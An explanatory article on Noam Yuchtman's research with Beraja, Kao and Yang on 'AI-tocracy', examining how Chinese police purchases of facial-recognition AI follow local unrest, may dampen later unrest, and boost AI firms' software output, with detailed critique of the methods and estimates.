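# Noam Yuchtman on AI-tocracy: how AI and autocracy reinforce each other

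## Who Noam Yuchtman is and what he asks about AI and autocracy

Noam Yuchtman is a political economist at the London School of Economics (LSE). With the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and David Yang, he has studied whether artificial intelligence and autocratic government strengthen each other, mostly by looking at what police in China buy from makers of facial-recognition software. They use the name AI-tocracy for a stable state in which AI entrenches an autocracy and the autocracy's demand for AI sustains innovation. Their work on China examines whether the software helps the regime keep control and whether police purchases lead to new products. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) looks at the foreign governments that import the technology.

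Yuchtman received his doctorate from Harvard in 2010 and then taught at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, as assistant professor until 2016 and associate professor until 2020, according to All Souls College's *Professor Noam Yuchtman*. He joined LSE in 2019 with a British Academy Global Professorship, according to LSE's *Professor Noam Yuchtman*, so the dates overlap with his last year at Berkeley. From 2023 to 2025 he was Drummond Professor of Political Economy at Oxford, and many web pages, including one at the University of Oxford, still list him there. He is now Hayek Professor of Political Economy at LSE. He was elected a Fellow of the British Academy in 2026, according to the Academy's *Professor Noam Yuchtman FBA*.

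### Earlier research

Before he worked on AI, Yuchtman studied how people come to accept or resist an autocratic state. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), which he wrote with Cantoni, Chen and others, tests whether the Chinese government could change students' political views by changing their textbooks. Provinces introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for entering students, so pupils one year apart studied different books. In a survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, those who had studied the new curriculum trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. But their views on the environment moved in the opposite direction to the one the government wanted, and their political behaviour hardly changed.

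Two experiments in Hong Kong studied resistance. For *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,200 university students how many of their classmates would join the yearly 1 July march against authoritarian rule. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates were planning to go. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely. Many theorists had assumed that people are more likely to protest when they expect more others to join. For *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. A year later, those students were more likely to attend again, although their political beliefs had not changed.

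That persistence gives a government a reason to act after the first protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) cite it in *AI-tocracy* to explain why local officials might buy facial recognition software after unrest. The officials expect more unrest, and the software could help them identify and deter people who would take part.

The other source of this work is Yuchtman's own project for his Global Professorship. It starts from places where growth came with partnerships between coercive states and private firms, including Britain in the Industrial Revolution and China after Mao. The British Academy's *Professor Noam Yuchtman* contrasts this with the conventional wisdom, which traces growth to "inclusive institutions" that constrain state elites and open political and economic power to others. Yuchtman proposed a model in which state coercion makes entrepreneurs and their capital more productive,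 for example by securing resources or cheap labour. A Chinese AI company with a police contract is a recent partnership of this kind, though the state mainly contributes data and money.

### Why autocracy and innovation should conflict

Yuchtman and his coauthors challenge the view that an autocracy should do badly at the technological frontier. On this view, a ruler has reason to fear new technology because technological change and growth erode the income and privileges he gets from his monopoly of power. Inventors and investors also have reason to fear a ruler who can take what they build without any court stopping him. Beraja and colleagues cite the example of Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba. They say the authorities detained him for months after he angered the Communist Party.

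Some autocracies have gained power from scientific research and paid for more of it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022), in a draft of *AI-tocracy*, give two examples. In the Soviet Union, the space programme brought the regime prestige, rocketry brought it weapons, and state money built up the largest community of scientists and engineers in the world. In Imperial Germany, state-funded institutes served the navy and the telegraph system and made discoveries of much wider use. The authors chose both examples from among the successes, so the examples cannot show how often such an arrangement works. The authors also grant that politics did costly damage to Soviet science under Stalin.

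From such cases the authors draw a general claim. In the working paper, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *AI-tocracy*, argue that innovation and autocracy can reinforce each other under two conditions:

1. The new technology strengthens the autocrat's hold on power.
2. The autocrat's demand for the technology stimulates further innovation in uses beyond those that benefit the autocrat directly.

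The first condition addresses the ruler's fear, because a ruler protected by the technology has a reason to want more of it. Without the second, the innovation would only produce better tools of repression. Tear gas would probably meet the first condition but not the second, because a government can buy any amount of it without helping anyone make a better product for shops or banks.

Neither condition removes the innovator's fear of expropriation. Yuchtman and his coauthors answer that the gains may outweigh this fear, and that a regime that will need the next version of a product can more credibly promise to leave its maker alone. AI-tocracy in the strict sense is therefore a self-sustaining equilibrium that arises only where the mutual reinforcement is strong enough to overcome expropriation risk and the other distortions of autocratic rule. They say this outcome is not inevitable, and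 they explicitly do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI or its AI industry mainly to repression.

AI is a candidate because it is a technology of prediction, a phrase that comes from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A facial-recognition system predicts which person in a database a face on camera belongs to. A government can use such predictions to track individuals, guess who is likely to join a protest, and aim rewards and punishments at particular people. That would satisfy the first condition. AI could meet the second because its developers need data, and data can be used repeatedly without being used up. A firm that works for the police may get access to government data on a scale it could not collect itself. If it can reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on them, in a commercial product, it saves money by using the same input in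 both markets. Economists call these savings economies of scope. A government contract also brings revenue, which helps a firm cover the fixed costs of research.

Democracies can have a similar loop. Yuchtman and his coauthors mention DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose work led to the internet. They think the loop matters more in autocracies because so much else there hinders innovation.

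### The data from China

All the tests within China use the same records, which the authors matched by place and date. The local unit is the prefecture, the administrative level below the province, and the data cover 344 prefectures.

"AI-tocracy" measures unrest using GDELT, a database that applies automated text analysis to news reports from around the world and records what happened, where and when. The data include 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, in three categories: protests, demands (for aid or a change of policy, for example) and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Censorship could distort these counts, but Yuchtman and his co-authors reply that the Chinese authorities have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that counts based on other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. The published article's summary table gives a mean of 2.419 events per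 prefecture and quarter over 8,167 observations, which comes to nearly 19,800 events, about twice the total in the text. The two counts cannot both describe the same set of events, though the absolute number matters less than it might because the regressions use standardised figures.

The data on purchases come from a Ministry of Finance database of 2,997,105 government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. To find the relevant ones, the authors listed 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial-recognition AI, including specialists such as Yitu and units within conglomerates such as Baidu, and searched for contracts those firms had won. Of these firms, 1,095 (14%) had won at least one public security contract, and together they had won 28,023 such contracts.

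In one of these contracts, dated 29 August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in the far north-east, ordered a facial-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. Few private customers could give a supplier that many faces to process.

Public security is a broad category in these data. It includes police departments, border control and national surveillance schemes such as the Skynet Project, but also "smart city" offices, some of which may only have wanted security for their own building. Yuchtman and his coauthors check that their findings on software hold without the doubtful cases. They also exclude contracts signed by provincial and central governments from the main analysis, because they need to tie each purchase to a prefecture. That removes almost 40% of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, a province they describe as surveillance-intensive.

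"AI-tocracy" uses new software as its measure of innovation. Chinese firms must register new releases and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Yuchtman and his co-authors sorted the registered products by intended customer, government or commercial, using a neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled examples. The network's median accuracy was 72%, so a fair number of products are misclassified. The paper calls the products "frontier innovation" for short, but concedes that most are small inventions in an advanced field and do little to advance the frontier.

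### Four ways of comparing

Prefectures with a lot of unrest differ from quiet ones in many ways, and firms that win police contracts differ from firms that don't. A correlation between unrest and purchases, or between contracts and software, would therefore be weak evidence of cause and effect. The studies use four methods to get stronger evidence. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

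**Fixed effects.** The basic regression for purchases has this form:

*purchases in prefecture i in the next quarter = β × unrest in i this quarter + a term for the prefecture + a term for the quarter + controls + error*

The two terms in the middle are the fixed effects. The first controls for permanent differences between prefectures, and the second controls for changes that affected all prefectures at the same time. Suppose a rich port normally buys six AI contracts a quarter and an inland prefecture buys one. After a protest inland, the port buys seven and the inland prefecture buys four, in a quarter when purchases rose by one in every prefecture. The port bought as many as expected, while the inland prefecture bought two more than expected, and β captures those two extra contracts. The textbook study used the same logic, with provinces and school cohorts in place of prefectures and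 quarters.

Fixed effects do not control for a change that affects one place at one time. If a factory closure leads workers to protest and also prompts the city to modernise its police, unrest and purchases will rise together without one causing the other.

To solve this problem, "AI-tocracy" uses the weather as an instrument, meaning something that shifts unrest but has no other connection with purchases. For example, two groups of towns might have the same grievances, but one group has dry weather and the other has thunderstorms. The dry towns average three episodes of unrest and then buy five contracts each, while the stormy towns average one episode and buy four. Dry weather therefore leads to two extra episodes and, through them, one extra contract, so the estimate is half a contract per episode. The factory closure does not bias this estimate, because closures do not follow thunderstorms.

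The authors start with 18 weather variables and let them interact with one another and with whether unrest is occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They then use LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps the useful predictors and discards the rest, to choose among the many combinations. This limits their freedom to pick a combination that happens to give the answer they want. They call the amount of unrest that the chosen variables predict conducive weather.

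This method works only if the weather affects purchases through unrest alone. Bad weather can also shrink police budgets by lowering incomes and tax revenue, so "AI-tocracy" controls for incomes and tax revenue. Linking the weather to unrest elsewhere should also help, since a storm does the same harm to a harvest whether or not there is unrest elsewhere. This safeguard is only partial, because one of LASSO's three leading predictors, thunder combined with visibility, does not involve unrest elsewhere.

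To estimate how contracts affect firms, the authors use an event study, which lines firms up by the date of their first contract instead of by calendar date. Suppose one firm wins its first contract in spring 2016 and another in autumn 2017. Each firm's winning quarter becomes its quarter zero. If both had been releasing two products a quarter, like firms without contracts, and release three a quarter from then on while the others stay at two, the gap after eight quarters is eight products. The quarters before zero matter as much as those after it, because if the winners had already been pulling ahead, the contract could hardly be the cause. The authors use only first contracts because a firm's performance on its first may help it win later ones.

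Yuchtman and his coauthors are most interested in public security contracts that a prefecture issued after a quarter of above-median unrest, which they call politically motivated. They acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing. A firm that wins such a contract may also gain something unrelated to policing, such as good connections in a city where officials are nervous. The researchers therefore compare it with a firm that won its first contract in the same kind of setting from another public body, such as a hospital or a school. If, for example, the police supplier releases twelve more products than before and the hospital supplier five more, they attribute the difference of seven to police work. This method is called a triple difference because it combines three contrasts: before and after the contract, firms that have one and firms that do not yet, and police and other buyers.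 It cannot remove differences in how the buyers choose. If police departments are better than hospitals at spotting firms that are about to grow, some of those seven products would have appeared anyway, and the researchers say they cannot absolutely rule this out.

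## Does facial recognition help an autocracy keep control?

Facial recognition can help a regime keep control only if the police buy it for that purpose and it works. "AI-tocracy" tests both conditions in China. Beraja and colleagues find that police buy more of it after local unrest, and that unrest then breaks out less easily in prefectures that have bought a lot. Their evidence is stronger for the first finding than for the second.

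### Unrest leads to purchases

In the study, when unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate hardly changes after controlling for the local economy, population, tax revenue and the AI the police already own.

The response is modest in ordinary units. One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events a quarter, far above the mean of 2.4, because a few places and quarters have very large numbers. One standard deviation of purchases is about 3.5 contracts. About 18 extra events therefore lead to about 0.7 of an extra contract, compared with the average prefecture's 1.7 contracts a quarter. This conversion is rough because the article describes the outcome as a number of contracts in one passage and as purchases per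 head in another.

The timing suggests that police buy in response to unrest rather than in anticipation of it. Purchases were only slightly higher before an episode, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. The 2021 working paper by Beraja and colleagues reports that schools, hospitals and other public bodies outside the security services did not detectably increase their AI purchases after unrest. A general enthusiasm for AI in local government is therefore unlikely to explain the jump in police purchases.

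Police also bought more cameras after unrest, with purchases rising by about 0.44 standard deviations, more than twice the rise in AI purchases. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. The fall in hiring is small (0.07 standard deviations) and significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero up to one time in ten. The authors take these changes as a sign that police used the software rather than buying it as "window dressing".

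### What the weather adds

Some third factor could still drive both unrest and purchases, so "AI-tocracy" uses the weather as an instrument for unrest. It predicts each day's local unrest from the 18 weather variables and unrest elsewhere in China, then adds up the daily predictions by quarter, because the purchase data are quarterly.

Without the information on unrest elsewhere, weather did not strongly predict local unrest. On many days nobody in China is ready to protest, so the weather makes no difference. When people are already protesting in several cities, it can help determine which others join them. Using LASSO, the authors also found no weather variable that predicted purchases. They count this result in their favour, because weather alone should have predicted purchases if storms changed police spending directly.

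The estimated effect of unrest on purchases rises from 0.20 in the basic regression to between 0.35 and 0.38 with the instrument. This range is probably too high. The procedure divides the data at random into ten parts, and a different division gives a different estimate. "AI-tocracy" repeats the procedure with 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine the division, and reports a median estimate of 0.241, which is much closer to the basic regression's 0.20. The paper's main result uses seed 1, whose estimate is at the 87th percentile. Other versions, including one that uses only rain, thunder and wind, also give positive and significant estimates, so the effect does seem to be positive.

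It is less clear why the weather matters. In the published version, the predictor that LASSO chose most often is thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere, and its weight is positive, so storms go with more unrest. One might expect more protest in dry weather, and the 2021 working paper called its predictor "fine weather". "AI-tocracy" suggests that extreme weather causes hardship, that governments may respond badly, and that weather can make it harder to mobilise police. These explanations weaken the case for using weather as an instrument, because a police chief who cannot get officers onto the streets in a storm has a reason to buy cameras and software even if nobody protests. Weather alone does not predict purchases, which counts against this concern but does not rule it out for stormy days when there is unrest in other cities.

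### Purchases reduce the response to a shock

Simply comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less facial recognition AI would not show whether it works, because police buy it where there has been unrest, and unrest tends to continue (the correlation between one quarter and the next is 0.30). The comparison could find the most unrest where police have the most AI, even if the AI were preventing a lot of unrest.

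The authors ask instead whether the same outside push produces less unrest where police have more AI. The push is conducive weather, the amount of unrest that the weather and events elsewhere predict. The regression has this form:

*unrest in prefecture i this quarter = β₁ × AI stock up to last quarter + β₂ × conducive weather + β₃ × (conducive weather × AI stock) + a term for the prefecture + a term for the quarter + controls + error*

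The AI stock is the number of public security AI contracts that the prefecture has accumulated. β₂, estimated at 0.918, is the effect of conducive weather on unrest where the stock is average. β₃, estimated at −0.227, is the change in that effect for each additional standard deviation of stock. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation increase in conducive weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the increase is 0.691, about a quarter less.

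The authors ran the same regression with other things in place of the AI stock:

| What the prefecture has more of | Effect of conducive weather on unrest | Change in that effect per standard deviation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Public security AI | 0.918 | −0.227 (0.115) |
| Public security AI combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 (0.228) |
| Cameras alone | 0.918 | +0.057 (0.079) |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.938 | −0.044 (0.030) |
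| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 (0.019) |

Cameras alone do not reduce the effect of conducive weather. This fits the authors' account of the technology, since footage of a crowd is of limited use until the police can identify the people in it. "AI-tocracy" states that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI and cameras combined halves the effect of conducive weather. The paper's coefficients imply a larger cut, of 62% with the controls shown here and up to 70% with others. But the authors measure the combination by multiplying the two stocks, and they substitute this product for the AI stock without also including each stock separately. The estimate therefore cannot show how much of the reduction comes from having both.

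The finding is that AI dampens the surges in unrest that conducive weather produces, not that a standard deviation of AI removes a quarter of all unrest. In average weather, a larger AI stock is associated with a reduction in unrest of only 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events per prefecture per quarter. Yuchtman and his co-authors do not rely on that number because police build up their stock where they expect trouble, which is the problem the study was designed to avoid.

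### How firm the finding is

The main estimate is imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level in two of the four specifications and narrowly misses that level in the other two, where it is significant at 10%. That difference matters less than the range of plausible values. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of −0.227 runs from about zero to −0.45, or from no effect to a halving. The size also depends on the instrument. The 2021 working paper, which started from 30 weather variables and used a different LASSO selection, reported a change of −0.366 on an effect of 0.762, nearly half.

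A bigger problem is that police AI, unlike the weather, isn't distributed almost at random. Prefectures with a lot of it may have better governments, which prevent unrest in other ways. *AI-tocracy* tests this using AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services. If better government were the explanation, unrest should also respond less to protest-conducive weather where those purchases are higher, but the estimate of −0.044 is small and not statistically significant.

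However, a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. Neither the article nor the appendix's tables on unrest report a test of the difference. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a difference of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.12, which is not statistically significant. This is only a rough guide, because both estimates come from the same data. The comparison supports the authors' reading, but less firmly than their text suggests.

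They also test three other explanations. Places with recent unrest might respond differently to the next shock, but the table shows almost no such pattern. Ambitious local leaders might both buy AI and suppress protest by other means, but adding an index of leaders' promotion prospects made no noticeable difference. Police hiring might matter, but controlling for it leaves the estimate at −0.272, nearly the same as before. Factors the data do not record could still affect the result. A police force that buys facial recognition might detain organisers or recruit informers at the same time, and the estimate for the software would then include the effect of those measures. The paper's evidence on how police use the software, such as identifying new faces at a protest or tracking suspects, is anecdotal.

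Censorship could produce the same result even if AI had no effect on unrest. If officials in prefectures with more AI kept a quarter of all events out of the news, the measured response to conducive weather would also shrink by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and cite the view that such news helps the central government monitor local officials. They also say that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

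That is true for purchases but only partly true for the effect of AI on unrest. One standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of conducive weather by about a third for protests and for threats, but by only 5% for demands, and the estimate for demands is far from significant. Threats are less sensitive than protests, so the equal reductions for the two count somewhat against censorship as the explanation, though the estimates are too imprecise to settle it. The similar counts from Radio Free Asia also count against censorship, but comparing overall levels cannot show whether under-reporting grows as a prefecture acquires AI.

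### Why people still protest

Many writers doubt that AI gives autocracies much control, and they often point to China. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent as digital control has deepened. They also cite the 2022 movement against Covid lockdowns, which grew over months despite censorship and surveillance and ended in direct criticism of the national leadership.

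A rising total does not contradict "AI-tocracy". Suppose that a province has 100 protests in one year, and that worsening grievances would lead to 160 in the next. If the police buy software that prevents 40 of those, there will still be 120. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance "may well be suppressing some dissent that would otherwise occur". The regressions in "AI-tocracy" could not detect a nationwide rise anyway, because they include a term for each quarter that removes changes common to all prefectures.

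Carrozza and colleagues' argument about trust is a more serious challenge. They suggest that people who know they are being watched may lose trust in the institutions watching them, and they cite research in which people with less trust protest more. If this is right, facial recognition could prevent protests this year but make more people want to protest later. The method in "AI-tocracy" would miss most of that later effect, because it measures how unrest responds to a shock within one quarter. But Carrozza and colleagues do not measure whether trust falls.

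In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction has a limit better software cannot remove. They imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police act on every alert, they waste resources and anger the public. If they raise the threshold for an alert, they miss real opponents.

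This argument applies to searches for unknown dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is much better at identifying people whom the state already has on file, which is closer to what facial recognition does when police want to know who attended a protest. One of their examples shows that a list of names can be useful without any prediction. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red, which barred them from moving around. They present this as an abuse that damaged the system's legitimacy, and they may well be right.

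A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found a related weakness in censorship software. People hide their views under repression, so the software has less useful data to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese data, its accuracy fell as prior censorship and repression increased, and fell most during crises. Facial recognition should suffer less from this problem because opinions are easier to hide than faces, although protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras.

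Bownds (2025) quotes the abstract of a more recent study, which argues that AI and other information technology help rulers more than civil society because rulers have better access to large administrative databases. The study reports statistical tests supporting the view that this strengthens control in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies. Because it considers AI together with other information technology, it cannot be used to check the estimates for facial recognition. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts, who studies censorship in China, expects a more even contest, with AI helping both organisers and governments, as social media did. For facial recognition, the argument about databases seems stronger, since protesters have no national register of faces to search.

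Software that discourages a small protest over unpaid wages may do little once a large part of the population is on the streets and the police cannot arrest everyone they recognise. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that street cameras in Iran did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and that the regime survived by extreme violence. "AI-tocracy" offers little evidence on such uprisings. Its data on unrest end in 2020 and leave out the few national events. The paper also declines to credit AI with most of China's political stability, though it adds "(yet)".

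Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime still needs people to act on what its cameras record, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Since Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI, they may have become more dependent on the loyalty of the officers they had. In the years that "AI-tocracy" covers, they apparently had enough willing officers to make the software useful. A government with a less reliable police force could buy the same system and get much less from it.

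## Does a surveillance state's demand help AI firms innovate?

Police purchases can sustain AI-tocracy only if they also help AI firms develop products for other customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) argue in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that they do, because police contracts give firms data. Their study and the second half of "AI-tocracy" both find that Chinese firms release more software after winning a police contract. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the data rather than from money or from the police choosing promising firms.

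### Why police data might lead to commercial products

The argument has four steps:

1. In some fields the state holds data that firms lack. A shop's cameras film its customers, while police cameras film the same faces all over a city and from many angles.
2. A firm gets access to these data by working for the police.
3. The firm can reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on them. Software that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next has to match faces across videos, and so does software that follows a shopper around a store.
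4. The firm gains more from this than it loses by moving engineers to government work.

For the first step, the authors quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, who said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. They also quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who said the government was the biggest source of data for such firms. Neither remark is a measurement, and Li was talking about data in general.

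The second step is mostly an inference. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman do not observe any transfer of data, but a firm can hardly analyse a city's video without handling it. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, asked whether the Chinese government restricts what firms may do with the data. The published paper allows for such legal limits, but points out that a firm could still reuse the trained algorithm. It treats reusing the algorithm as equivalent to reusing the data.

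A simple model shows why the fourth step needs testing. It splits the effect of extra government data into parts:

*change in commercial software = direct effect of reusing the data + effect through the firm's private data + effect through other reusable inputs + effect through staff and equipment*

A surveillance state's demand directly helps AI firms innovate, and reusable inputs other than data, such as software for storing large datasets, add to the gain. The gain shrinks if a firm stops collecting its own data, or if police work takes engineers or equipment away from commercial products. The total effect could therefore be zero or negative.

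### Police contracts with more and less data

A police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compare police contracts with one another. They call a contract data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident when it signed, and data-scarce otherwise. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 had a data-rich contract.

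Three years after their first contract, firms with data-rich contracts had gained about 1.9 more commercial products and 2.9 more government products than firms with data-scarce contracts. The commercial difference equals about 20% of what firms had produced before that contract. It was 1.0 after one year, fell to 0.5 after eighteen months and rose to 0.8 after two years.

Firms with data-scarce contracts also produced about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. The total gain for firms with data-rich contracts was therefore about 7.7 products, only a quarter of which is associated with the extra cameras. The rest may partly reflect data too, since a prefecture with few cameras still has some footage, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of that data from the other benefits of a contract.

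Controlling for the contract's value, its tasks and the prefecture's wealth hardly changes the estimates, nor does leaving out Beijing and Shanghai. The estimates also hold for firms working outside their home province, where local connections should matter less. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they did have more data to handle.

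Bombardini questioned the use of cameras per resident as the measure. Suppose Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, and Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras. By that measure Daqing is the richer source of data, although Harbin films far more people. The authors reply that seeing the same face many times is what matters for training. Their results are similar when they use the total number of cameras, though this does not test Bombardini's suggestion to multiply cameras by population.

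A more serious possibility is that prefectures with many cameras choose firms with better prospects. Winners of data-rich contracts were older, had more capital (an average of $35.3 million, against $19.9 million) and had already released more software. Firm fixed effects account for permanent differences between firms, and the winners had not been pulling ahead before the contract. But a police department might recognise potential not yet visible in a firm's output.

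"AI-tocracy" tries to rule out selection by comparing police contracts with contracts from other public bodies. It finds a similar gain and argues that, because selection often runs in the opposite direction in this comparison, selection could not explain both results. But the paper's summary table contradicts this, showing that police suppliers were also older, better capitalised and more productive than suppliers to other public bodies. A footnote gives capital figures that fit the argument but do not match the table. The comparison therefore does little to rule out selection.

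Bombardini also thought the effect was very large. She put it at about 10% more software in the version she discussed, and compared that to a 10% subsidy. If the data are worth that much, firms should accept less money for contracts that provide data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) report in an earlier version of *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that data-rich contracts did attract lower bids and more bidders. This supports the idea that firms value the data, but having more bidders also gives the police a better chance of picking the best firm.

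The 2021 version also uses a model of directed technical change to assess whether such a policy is good for the country. In the model, innovators choose between government software, commercial software and products that need no data. Under some conditions, a surveillance state's demand makes the whole economy grow faster. But it also draws innovators towards data-intensive products, takes resources away from consumption and infringes civil liberties, so citizens can end up worse off even when growth rises. Bombardini called the harm to freedom and privacy the "elephant in the (Zoom) room". The published version drops the model and leaves the trade-off to later work.

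### Contracts that follow unrest

Police also buy facial recognition to catch thieves, so even if firms benefit from police data in general, that would not show that repression helps innovation. "AI-tocracy" therefore looks at politically motivated contracts. Beraja and colleagues find that two years after its first such contract, a firm has released about 10 more products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have, about five of them commercial.

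The result is weaker in the comparison with firms that won their first contract from a hospital or other non-security body after similar unrest. The table gives the number of extra products after two years, with standard errors in brackets. The controls are the firm's size before the contract and the contract's value.

| Comparison | All software | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With firms that have no contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 3.5 (1.5) | 5.1 (2.4) |
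| With non-security suppliers | 9.8 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.3) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| With non-security suppliers, with controls | 4.0 (3.8) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| With non-security suppliers, unrest predicted from weather | 7.5 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| The same, with controls | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.5 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.6) |

With the controls, the advantage of police suppliers falls from 9.8 products to 4.0 and is no longer statistically significant. Most of the fall occurs because the estimated gain from a non-security contract rises from 0.8 products to 4.6. Much of the apparent advantage of police work may therefore come from larger contracts or larger firms.

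The authors reply that controlling for contract value removes too much of the effect, because money is one way a contract helps a firm innovate. That is a fair point if the question is whether police contracts help firms at all, but the argument about data holds only if they help more than hospital contracts of the same value. The reply also doesn't apply to firm size, which the contract cannot have affected because the authors measure it beforehand. They combine size and contract value in a single index, so their estimates cannot show which matters more.

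The weather-based estimates are better evidence for an effect. For these, the authors call a contract politically motivated if it follows a quarter in which the weather instrument predicted above-median unrest. With controls, police suppliers still gain 4.1 more products, and their commercial gain is 1.6. Both estimates are significant. A police contract probably leads to more products than an ordinary government contract does, but the difference is closer to four products than to ten.

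"AI-tocracy" finds no evidence that police contracts signed after unrest lead to less commercial software than those signed in quiet times. If anything, they lead to more. The 2021 model suggests the opposite might happen, because political demands could pull firms away from commercial work.

### What the extra software is worth

All these results are based on counts of products, most of which are small inventions. The findings don't just reflect minor updates, because they also hold for new products and major new versions alone. They hold, too, for video facial recognition alone, which is harder than recognition in still images. Firms with more software also have higher market values.

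The split between government and commercial products is less reliable, because the classifier was only 72% accurate. The authors say it recognises government software very well and tends to put doubtful commercial products in a third, general category. If so, the estimated commercial gain is more likely to be too low than too high. The total does not depend on this split.

"AI-tocracy" also uses exports as a sign that firms have reached the technological frontier. Firms with a politically motivated contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with a non-security contract, which the paper describes as a tripling. Yet only 1% of firms that had won a politically motivated contract exported between 2014 and 2021. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few large groups drive the estimate, which is possible because the regression gives more weight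 to firms with more subsidiaries. The export records come largely from a list of surveillance technology bought by governments, so they show that foreign governments wanted the products but provide little information about success with private customers.

A gain for the winners could still be a loss for the industry if they took staff and customers from rivals. The authors look for this among firms that never won a contract:

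- **Firms based in the same prefecture as a winner** showed almost no change.
- **Firms with the same parent company as a winner** released 1.4 more commercial products over two years, but no more software in total.
- **Firms based in a prefecture that had unrest** released 24 more products over two years.

None of this points to harm. But the figure of 24 is more than twice the gain from winning a contract, which seems too large for a spillover. AI firms may instead have been growing fast in the kinds of cities where unrest occurs. The authors suggest that the total effect on facial-recognition innovation is positive, but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it reduced innovation in other kinds of AI.

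### Government venture capital

The Chinese state also supports AI firms by investing in them. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the investments of 1,863 government funds, many of which invest in companies through other funds. The paper puts the funds' total at $912 billion across all industries, with $184 billion going to AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year for AI firms, compared with the paper's figure of $5.6 billion a year for government purchases of AI.

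Government venture capital went to only 9,623 of the 1.4 million AI firms in the official register, a count that comes from searching for terms as broad as "automation" and "big data". But SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford, describes the AI money as going to all 1.4 million.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are more spread out and relatively more common in poorer ones. Government funds also back firms with weaker track records; at the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software. Output at government-backed firms then grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. Part of the difference in growth may come from the lower starting point, because a firm that goes from one product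 to six has grown by 500%.

Among firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% received government investment first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat government investment as a sign that a firm is promising or fits future policy. They add that political connections and corruption may also play a part, and that it is unclear whether the returns justify the spending.

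This study shows that the Chinese state pays for AI innovation, but not that it does so to keep control. It does not measure repression and has no data on unrest or police purchases. AI also makes up about the same share of government funds' investments (23%) as of private funds' (21%).

### How far the mechanism reaches

The argument about data applies to democracies too. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* lists health records and satellite data among the other valuable data that governments hold, and gives the example of a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. "AI-tocracy" cites Israel's military-backed technology sector and France's nuclear programme alongside DARPA in the United States. An autocracy may find it easier to collect data on people and share them with firms, because privacy law restricts it less.

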